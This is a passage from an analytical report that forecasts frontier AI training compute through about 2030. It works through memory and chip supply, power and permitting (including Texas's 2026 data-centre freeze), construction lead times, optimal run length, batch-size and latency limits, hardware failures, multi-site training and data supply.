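Memory supply looks harder to expand. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company also describes its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes sales still under negotiation (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*). Signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

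The contracts are better evidence than the forecast, because customers have to put down deposits. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports these deposits and management's claim that customers want more than twice what SK Hynix can supply. Management also warned that more factories will not increase supply proportionally, since advanced memory takes more work to produce and finer circuits now add less capacity. It expects the whole DRAM market to grow by only about 25% in 2027. If AI needs more than that, manufacturers will have to divert memory from phones and PCs, as they did in 2024.

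Chip designers can also stretch the supply of memory by putting less in each product. Some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight. SK Hynix says this lets them build more AI systems from a limited number of memory chips. Having less memory could lower utilisation, but a count of H100-equivalents does not reflect the change.

### Are there enough chips for one large system?

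World production could supply 34 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 even if growth slowed sharply. The table starts from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year, and does not subtract retired chips. The middle row assumes the lowest production growth in Epoch AI's 2024 range and that the performance of each chip improves 1.35x a year.

| Growth in compute sold each year | World stock, end of 2029 | Share that 34 million would take | Power for the whole stock |
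|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 million | 46% | about 50 GW |
| 1.75x | 280 million | 12% | about 125 GW |
| 2.5x, the recent trend | 870 million | 4% | about 330 GW |

In the middle row, a developer with 15% of the world's compute could build the system by committing 80% of its share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. With no growth in sales, the system would take almost half the world's stock, and no developer is likely to get that much.

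The power requirements in the last column are a reason to doubt the bottom row. If sales keep growing at the recent rate, the world's AI chips would need about 330 GW by the end of 2029, more than two-thirds of the average power the United States generated in 2023. Most of the increase would come in the last two years. If power companies can't supply it, customers will have no reason to buy the chips. The column assumes 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent for chips sold up to 2025 (roughly what OpenAI's data centres used), 0.65 kW for those sold in 2026, and the 1.28x annual improvement after that.

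### How much power one run could get

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI first estimated how much power a run would need. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling raises the total to 1,700 watts. The 16,000 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B therefore required about 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large. By 2030, however, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power requirement 24-fold:

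27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power supply on US data centres, which had a capacity of about 40 GW. If capacity grew by 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030, of which uses other than AI would take 60 GW. If the largest AI company controlled a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. After allowing for uncertainty in each step, Epoch AI estimated 2 to 45 GW for a run distributed across several sites, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It estimated 1 to 5 GW for a single campus.

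Later estimates fall within that range. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that the power used by the largest training runs had grown by 2.1x a year, which would bring it to about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, jointly estimated that the largest run of 2030 would use 4 to 16 GW. The $300 billion system would therefore need about as much power as the trend predicts. The estimates are only partly independent, because they all assume similar progress in chips.

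Growth since 2024 suggests that the study's forecast of 30 GW for all AI in the United States in 2030 was too low. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Together they would then have more than a third of that 30 GW, though some of their capacity may be abroad.

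Their power is spread over many sites, however, and the largest site still has only about 1 GW, the bottom of the range the study gave for one campus in 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging. A 10 GW run would almost certainly have to use several sites at once, and whether it could depends on how well training works across distant sites.

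### Why power takes so long

Power plants cost little compared with the chips they supply. Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build without carbon capture and $2,500 with it, while a kilowatt's worth of H100s cost about $17,000. Paying for all the plants and fuel they needed would add about 20% to developers' hardware costs. That proportion would rise to about 40% by 2030, because hardware prices per operation are falling faster than energy use per operation.

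Time is the bigger problem. When Epoch AI wrote the study, a gas or solar plant took less than two years to build, but a new plant waited about five years on average for a connection to the US grid. Transformers could take two years to arrive, and long-distance power lines took about ten years, often because of local opposition. A developer can avoid much of this delay by generating power on site, but gas plants may need new pipelines.

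The power column in the table above gives a rough test of what is possible. In the middle row, power for AI grows by about 25 GW a year worldwide. The United States alone added gas plants at that average rate between 2000 and 2010, so building at this pace has a precedent. At the recent rate of sales growth, the world would have to add about 160 GW for AI in 2029 alone. Sales of computing power will therefore probably grow more slowly than 2.5x a year before the end of the decade, unless efficiency improves much faster than it has.

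### Texas in 2026

Requests for power are a poor guide to what developers will build. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). By then, the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 GW from more than 1,800 projects, although demand on the grid has never gone much above 90 GW.

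ERCOT sorted many of the requests in September. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that 204 projects (66.4 GW) provisionally qualified for the top category. Another 158 projects (127.9 GW) went into a second category for further study, and ERCOT excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW) from its first group assessment. Counting the whole queue would have overstated the best-supported demand about sevenfold. Even 66.4 GW is a lot for one state, and some of it may never materialise.

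The audit also stopped projects that were ready. ERCOT suspended approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more, and in September Abbott halted their environmental permits. The state resumed permits on 16 November, but according to The National Law Review, there was still no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, despite reports that the freeze was over. Data centres with permits may therefore still have been unable to get power.

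Politics could prolong the delay. Residents from both parties had opposed data centres over pollution, water use and grid reliability, and Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

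A few months' delay in one state barely changes a forecast for 2030, but it matters more that the decision came with little warning in a state that had welcomed data centres. A plan for 10 GW that relies on one state's grid now carries a risk that no engineering estimate includes. Developers can reduce that risk by building in several states or generating their own power. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, argues that the Texas projects going ahead are mostly those with their own power and a committed customer.

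### Buildings

Construction seems to be the easiest physical limit to overcome. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, the builder, Crusoe, aimed to have 1.2 GW by 2026, two years after construction began. The cloud company Oracle told investors in September that six of the eight buildings were ready, and Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that these six provide 618 MW.

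If the last two buildings are the same size, the campus will have about 820 MW. This may fall short of 1.2 GW only because the two figures measure different things. Companies often count just the power for computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads can take up to 30% of a site's total.

Installation adds a further delay between the sale of a chip and its first use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install them in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Even a short delay matters when sales are growing this fast. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and only 12 million if it was six. A forecaster who counts every chip sold as running could therefore overstate working capacity by a quarter or more.

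### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

The 2025 article in which Epoch AI argued that investors will proceed in stages also estimates the lead time at each level of investment.

| What the developer has to wait for | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
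| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarises the pattern as about one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. The table fits that rule fairly well, since lead time rises by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion. However, most of the increase comes in the last step and depends on a single estimate for new factories.

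A constant lead time would not slow growth, since a developer facing a three-year wait could order three years ahead. Growth slows when the wait keeps getting longer and investors want to see the results of one stage before they pay for the next. If compute would otherwise grow by a factor *g* each year, and each tenfold increase adds *d* years to the lead time, then:

years per tenfold increase = 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) + *d*

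Epoch AI started from OpenAI's compute, which was worth about $15 billion in mid-2025 and growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If it takes a year longer, or 3.9 years, growth falls to 1.8x a year.

The article's best-known result is that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. At the trend rate of 2.2x a year, growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion (a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps) takes 5.3 years, which gives the 2030 date. The 2035 date is harder to reproduce, because the rule can be read in several ways and Epoch AI explains that the delays accumulate without giving a formula.

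| How the rule applies | Delay | Date of the trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No increase in lead time | None | Late 2030 |
| One extra year per tenfold step | 1.8 years | Mid-2032 |
| One extra year for the first step, two for the second | 2.6 years | Mid-2033 |
| Each stage ordered only once the last is running | 2.9 years | Late 2033 |
| The cluster's full lead time added to the trend | 4.5 years | Early 2035 |

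Only the last reading gives 2035, and it counts part of the delay twice. Under the same rule, a $15 billion stock already has a lead time of about 2.7 years, and OpenAI grew by 2.2x a year despite that. The stated rule therefore supports a date of 2032 or 2033. Even a year per tenfold step may be too much. Epoch AI says later in the article that the increase could be "4 months instead of 8 months" per step, which implies a central estimate of eight. Eight months per step would put the cluster at the beginning of 2032.

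### Can developers shorten the wait?

Epoch AI also gives some objections to its own argument. xAI built the first Colossus data centre, for more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, put up the buildings of a large campus in parallel, and start using each one as it opens. A government that treated AI as a national emergency could probably speed things up further.

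Colossus shows how quickly a determined company can build and install a computing cluster, but xAI was buying a type of chip already in mass production. A developer that needs 34 million H100-equivalents can't match that speed unless the memory and wafer factories have already expanded. The 122 days are therefore better evidence about the second and third rows of the lead-time table than about the last.

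The longer lead times seem to be shrinking too. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre, with more than 1.5 GW, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, it expected the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In October 2026, TSMC announced the extra factory in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC must have begun planning before the announcement, and both dates could slip, but neither suggests a typical wait of four to five years.

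OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 shows no sign of the predicted slowdown either, though this may be partly because OpenAI can use chip factories that others had already ordered and compute that others would have used. A reasonable forecast would add four to eight months per tenfold increase and keep a full year as the pessimistic case.

### How much of the world's compute one developer can take

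The leading developers could grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, according to Epoch AI. Together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. These two companies, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had less than half in total. Other companies used the rest for tasks such as recommending videos and running smaller models.

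A simple calculation shows how long the leaders can keep outgrowing everyone else. If two developers start with a share *s*, their compute grows by a factor *g* a year and the world's by a factor *w*, then after *t* years:

share = *s* × (*g* ÷ *w*)ᵗ

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share of the total grew by a factor of 1.33. If the two developers' share grows at that rate each year from 20% at the start of 2026, it would double about every 2.4 years, reaching 40% in mid-2028 and 80% in late 2030.

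The two leading developers will probably reach a limit before they hold a combined 80% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta own about a third of it and need much of that themselves, and long-term contracts tie up a lot of the rest. Other developers want more compute too. If the practical limit for the two leading developers is 50%, they will reach it in 3.2 years, in early 2029.

AI developers can sometimes rent computing capacity from a competitor. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. That was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025, so growing this way can be expensive.

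A single training run has more room to grow. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it ran, and that this capacity was growing by 2.3x a year. If training compute grows by 5x a year and longer runs account for 1.4x of that, the cluster's speed has to grow by about 3.6x a year. The run's share of world capacity would then grow by about 1.55x a year and reach 26% around 2030. That is the largest share in the central case of Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate. If runs stop getting longer, the share would grow by 2.2x a year and reach 26% in about three years.

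Once the leaders can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. With capital expenditure growing by 1.7x a year and price-performance by 1.4x, the world's compute grows by about 2.4x a year. Continued growth of 4x a year would require capital expenditure to grow by 2.9x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2029, about 8% of what the world now produces in a year.

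## Checking what a single training run can use

A $300 billion system with 34 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in eight and a half months at 40% utilisation, 600 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This assumes that a single run can keep all the chips busy, which is far from certain. Each training step needs the result of the one before, so extra chips help only if they can share the work within a step and exchange results quickly enough. The run also has to finish before its methods are out of date, survive constant hardware failures and have enough data.

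### How long a run should last

Epoch AI analyzed 38 models and estimated that the length of training runs has grown by about 1.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. How much longer runs can get depends on whether the extra computation is worth more than the progress in chips and methods that the developer misses.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, treated this as a choice of starting date. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed deadline and starts *T* years before it. Each dollar of hardware then works for *T* years. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the ones chosen at the start are worse than those available at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gT). The value of the run is therefore proportional to:

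T × e^(−gT)

The derivative is e^(−gT) × (1 − gT), which is zero when T = 1/g. An extra month of training is worth more than a month of progress in chips and methods if the run is shorter than 1/g, and less if it is longer.

To find *g*, the forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each yearly growth factor and adds the results. Hardware price-performance grows by 1.37x a year, which contributes 0.31. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year, which contributes 1.10. The total is 1.41, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.5 months. Better methods are the main reason the best length is this short, since with hardware progress alone it would be more than three years.

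Epoch AI uses yearly improvements of 1.35x in hardware and 3x in methods to calculate a limit on run length of 8.6 months, which it rounds to nine. The interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, run lengths would reach this limit in May 2027, though the date could be as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029.

The calculation leaves out growth in budgets, on the assumption that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run and so has no reason to wait for a bigger budget. If it could not add them, budgets growing by 2.5x a year would shorten the best length to about five months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer adds chips as money arrives but keeps the methods it started with. Their equation gave 10.2 months with their older growth rates and gives 6.8 months with the rates used here. The 6.8-month figure is below 8.5 months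 because a growing cluster does much of its work late in the run, so starting later loses little computation and gains better methods.

These differences matter less than they seem to, because the value of a run changes slowly near its peak.

| Run length | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 95% |
| 8.5 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 93% |
| 18 months | 69% |
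| 24 months | 45% |

A developer that trained for a year would lose only 7% of the value, and its chips would perform 41% more operations than in 8.5 months. A forecast of operations could therefore be too low if it treated nine months as a strict maximum.

There is also evidence that developers do not choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which is within most of the model's limits. But on average the GPUs were 2.5 years old and gave about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Longer runs did not consistently use worse hardware, although the model implies they should. The model also ignores the value chips keep after a run, when the owner can use them for something else.

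In a later comment on that post, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantage of releasing late, but he still expected a limit of roughly a year. Competition gives developers the same reason to stop that the formula describes, so nine months is a reasonable central assumption and a year is a reasonable maximum. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer can keep training compute growing at the same rate only by expanding its clusters faster.

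### Sharing the work of one step

In each training step, the model processes one batch of text, and the software then adjusts the parameters. Developers divide the work within a step in several ways, usually all at once:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups then combine their adjustments.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the large matrix multiplications inside each layer of the network. The chips have to exchange partial results at almost every layer.
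- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips, so that text moves through them as on an assembly line.

Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Developers can place the experts on different chips.

A pipeline leaves chips idle while the first pieces of text pass through its stages. With *N* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the chips are idle for (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m) of the time. For eight stages, that is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they need about twice as many pieces as stages.

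Cutting the work into smaller pieces creates another problem, because chips calculate much faster than they move data. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To keep it fully occupied, the matrices it multiplies must have at least about 900 rows and columns. If a developer divides the same model and batch among more chips, each chip's share eventually becomes too small, and the chip waits for data. A bigger batch gives each chip more work, but this helps only up to a point.

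### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample, from which the software estimates the best direction in which to adjust the parameters. When batches are small, doubling their size makes the estimate so much better that training needs only half as many steps. Once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little. The critical batch size is the point where returns start to diminish. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chipmaker Cerebras, give the standard relation for training a model to a chosen level of accuracy with batches of *B* tokens:

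tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B ÷ critical batch size)

Dividing by *B* gives the number of steps:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ B)

| Batch size | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |
| Critical | 2 times the minimum | 2 times the minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |

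A training run needs a minimum number of steps, however large the batch. Each step also takes a minimum time, because signals need time to travel and the layers have to run in order. Together, these minimums set the shortest possible duration for any run, however many chips it uses.

### Where efficiency falls and where scaling stops

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among a given set of chips. They count efficiency as noticeably reduced when utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For a three-month run on H100s in ordinary servers, this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 40 times the estimate for Grok 4, a gap that growth of 5x a year would close in a little over two years.

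The cause is the limited bandwidth (data per second) of the connections between servers. The threshold was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Between the two generations, server computing speed roughly tripled while network bandwidth only doubled, so a faster chip can make this problem worse.

A developer can go beyond the threshold, but each added chip contributes less. In this range, utilisation is typically inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips perform only 4.6 to 5.6 times as much computation.

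The latency wall is a stricter limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a network with 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a minimum of 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication. They also use the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest possible run then follows:

- Each layer needs two multiplications in sequence when the model processes the text and two more to calculate the adjustments. A step takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
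- Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for about 2.2 billion steps.
- At 4 million tokens per step, the model trains on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, it has 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
- The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Twice as many steps would allow twice the tokens and twice the parameters, and so four times the compute. Errors in the assumptions are squared in the same way, which is why Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe their result as uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

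### Why two estimates of the wall agree

In its 2024 study of limits to scaling, Epoch AI put the latency wall at 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP. This range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure but rests on very different assumptions. One of the study's worked examples gives 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

| Assumption | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI's example | Effect on tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
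| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 15 times as many |
| Duration | 3 months | 9 months | 3 times as many |
| Minimum time per layer | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds | 3.3 times fewer |
| Number of layers | 100 | About 850 | 8.5 times fewer |

The study's other figures imply the 850 layers. Its batch size matches the one GPT-4 is rumoured to have reached. Together, the four differences multiply the number of tokens by only 1.6. Squaring that gives 2.6 times the compute, which accounts for the gap between 2.3 × 10³¹ and 6 × 10³¹. The estimates agree largely because generous assumptions about batches and time happen to offset cautious ones about layers and delays.

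The low end of Epoch AI's range reflects slower communication between servers. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, the minimum time per layer could rise to about 400 microseconds, which would lower the wall to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Evidence for larger batches and faster links

The biggest uncertainty in both estimates is how fast the critical batch size grows with the scale of training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, because a better model has smaller errors left, which take a larger sample to detect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found growth closer to a cube root. Using that rule raises the simulation's efficiency threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

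Later work points to something in between. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens and not on the size of the model. They also cite a formula from Zhang and colleagues, who define the critical size more strictly, as the point where training needs 20% more tokens than the minimum:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

Under the Chinchilla rule, the critical batch size therefore grows with compute to the power of about 0.24. The formula gives 36 million tokens per batch for a run on 15 trillion tokens, and about 260 million for the quadrillion tokens that a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use. The second figure is a huge extrapolation, since the formula comes from a model with 302 million parameters and the run would train one with about 50 trillion. Still, 4 million tokens looks too low for a frontier run.

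Developers can also change the batch size during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size at different stages of training for two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. It was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. When the 1B model was trained with small batches first and larger ones later, it reached a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. If the same saving were possible near the latency wall, the largest run could use about three times as much compute.

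In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches of up to 2 million tokens were still below the critical size in a run of only 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang's formula gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens for that run, although the two tests use different criteria. The theory is also in dispute. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the standard relation between steps and tokens no longer holds for current training methods, but Bergsma and colleagues found that it fitted their results well except at very small batch sizes.

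Better connections between chips would help too. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, cutting all delays tenfold raises the efficiency threshold for H100s to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every chip at the speed normally available only inside a server raises it to 4 × 10²⁹, and doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, Nvidia's connections for its newer Blackwell chips reach 900 gigabytes per second in groups of up to about 600 chips, compared with 50 gigabytes per second for the usual network between H100 servers.

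The $300 billion system would probably lose a little efficiency. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the threshold rises with the square of the run's duration, from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months to about 1.6 × 10²⁹ in 8.5 months. A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost twice that size, would lose a further 15% to 20% of its output. This estimate assumes H100-era networks and 4-million-token batches, so the true loss could easily be smaller.

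### Hardware failures

While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, and 34 million would have one about every five seconds. A single failed chip can stop the whole run, because the others need its results.

Developers protect themselves by regularly saving the state of the model, known as checkpointing. After a failure, they restart from the last saved copy. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work. If each save takes *c* seconds, the interval between saves is *t* and failures occur every *F* seconds on average, the share of time lost is:

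c ÷ t + t ÷ (2F)

The best interval between saves is √(2cF), where c is the time each save takes and F is the average time between failures. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's saves took 2.5 seconds, which gives an interval of about four minutes and a loss of about 2% of the run's time. If saves took as long in a larger cluster, the loss would rise to 17% with a million GPUs and about half with 34 million. With 70 million, failures would come as often as the system could save.

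Saving to the memory of other GPUs in the cluster is faster than saving to storage. Epoch AI calculates that saving a model like Llama this way would take 0.32 seconds, even with four copies, and would raise the limit from 70 million to about 560 million GPUs. It finds no practical limit for the larger models that such clusters would train, but that calculation leaves out the length of the run and so greatly underestimates the size of the models.

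The conclusion still seems right when the calculation includes the run's length. A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 50 trillion parameters. If 34 million GPUs shared the work of saving four copies, each would need about 1.4 milliseconds, and the run would lose around 2% of its time.

That figure does not include recovery. Restoring Llama's state from storage would take about five minutes, which is too slow when something fails every five seconds. Spare servers would have to take over almost at once, or the rest of the cluster would have to keep working during the recovery. Newer chips ease the problem because each is equivalent to several H100s, so the cluster has fewer parts that can fail. Failures are a demanding engineering problem, but they probably don't set a ceiling on the size of a training run.

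### Training across several sites

Developers may have to spread a run over several data centres because no single site has enough power. The sites exchange adjustments after every step, so the distance between them makes each step take longer.

Epoch AI considered US data centres on a fibre-optic loop of 11,000 kilometres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and the sites need two trips to synchronise, so each training step takes at least 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million steps in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest run would be 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that distance is unlikely to be the main constraint. But with batches of 4 million tokens, the same calculation gives only 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the scale that the $300 billion system could reach. Whether distance matters therefore depends on the critical batch size.

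Bandwidth between sites is easier to expand. A single modern network switch carries 51.2 terabits per second and would need about five seconds to exchange the adjustments to a model's 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can install many switches and more fibre. Epoch AI expects connections of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The cost would be modest compared with that of the chips.

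There is little public evidence of how well this works. The study's example is Gemini Ultra, which Google reportedly trained across several data centres, but the distance between them is unclear. Developers may also need multi-site training less than the study assumed. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. That is close to the 3.6x a year that the largest run would need after accounting for longer training runs.

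### The supply of useful data

The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web had about 500 trillion after duplicates were removed. Epoch AI calculated that, under the Chinchilla rule, a training run that used all of it once would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Datasets have been growing by 2.7x a year, according to a later Epoch AI report. At that rate, the largest would reach 500 trillion tokens around the beginning of 2028.

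A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about a quadrillion tokens, twice as many as the indexed web contains. The developer could train on the same text more than once, or train a model twice as large on half as many tokens, with some loss of efficiency. It could also use images and video, which Epoch AI estimates are worth roughly another 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for private data, repetition and the removal of poor material, the study's estimate is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video.

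Models can also write their own training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in mathematics and programming, because the developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI estimates, very speculatively, that replacing natural data this way would about double the compute needed for a run. If the checks are unreliable, the quality of the data may stop improving however much compute the developer uses, and a model that trains too much on its own output may get worse.

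### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. It is now a large part of how developers build reasoning models. According to a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage of training with a smaller model.

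Training for reasoning loosens the limit on data more than the other limits. Epoch AI expects it to use compute to generate training data, so human-written material could grow much more slowly than training compute. Generation can take most of the compute budget. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so a developer that generates four attempts for each one it trains on uses a third more compute for generation than for training. The developer then needs suitable tasks and reliable ways to score the attempts more than it needs text.

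Training across several sites should also become easier, because chips that generate attempts can work separately. They only need to send back finished text and receive an updated model from time to time, which requires much less bandwidth than exchanging adjustments at every step.

Long tasks could, however, create a latency wall well below the one for ordinary training, because a model writes each token after the last. Suppose an attempt at a task takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 100 a second. Each attempt then takes about 17 minutes, so a run of 8.5 months has time for only about 22,000 rounds if every update waits for fresh attempts. To use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in total, each round would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over half of the estimated compute for training GPT-4. Developers can overlap the rounds by training on slightly outdated attempts, but it is unclear how far they can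 do this without slowing the model's progress.

### The limits in order

Duration is the first limit to apply, because run lengths should reach their economic limit around 2027. The table ranks the other limits by the size of run at which they start to matter.

| Limit | Training compute | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web, used once | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Developers need repetition, other media or generated data |
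| Bandwidth within a cluster | About 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 3 months, 1.6 × 10²⁹ in 8.5 months | Each added chip contributes less |
| Bandwidth and distance between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP | Steps take longer; larger batches and more fibre help |
| Hardware failures, with saving to storage | About 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8.5 months | Developers have to save to GPU memory |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP | More chips no longer help |

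Only the latency wall is a strict limit, and it is at least ten times beyond what the $300 billion system could do. For a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, data and bandwidth are the most likely problems, and both would make the run less valuable or efficient without preventing it. In its study, Epoch AI likewise expected power and chip supply to limit training before latency or data did. A forecaster can reflect this by keeping the run length at about nine months and lowering utilisation from 40% to perhaps 33% for runs above 10²⁹ FLOP.

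## Combining the steps into a forecast

The earlier steps give three amounts of training compute for each future year: what the budget buys, what the supply of chips and power allows, and what a single run can use. The forecast for that year is the smallest of them:

training compute = min(budget limit, supply limit, run limit)

The first two limits use the same equation with different numbers of chips:

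budget limit = (hardware budget ÷ price per FLOP/s) × utilisation × duration

supply limit = world's AI computing speed × share one run can get × utilisation × duration

The run limit is the latency wall, beyond which adding chips no longer helps. All three amounts are in FLOP and can be compared only if they are calculated for the same date, run length and utilisation.

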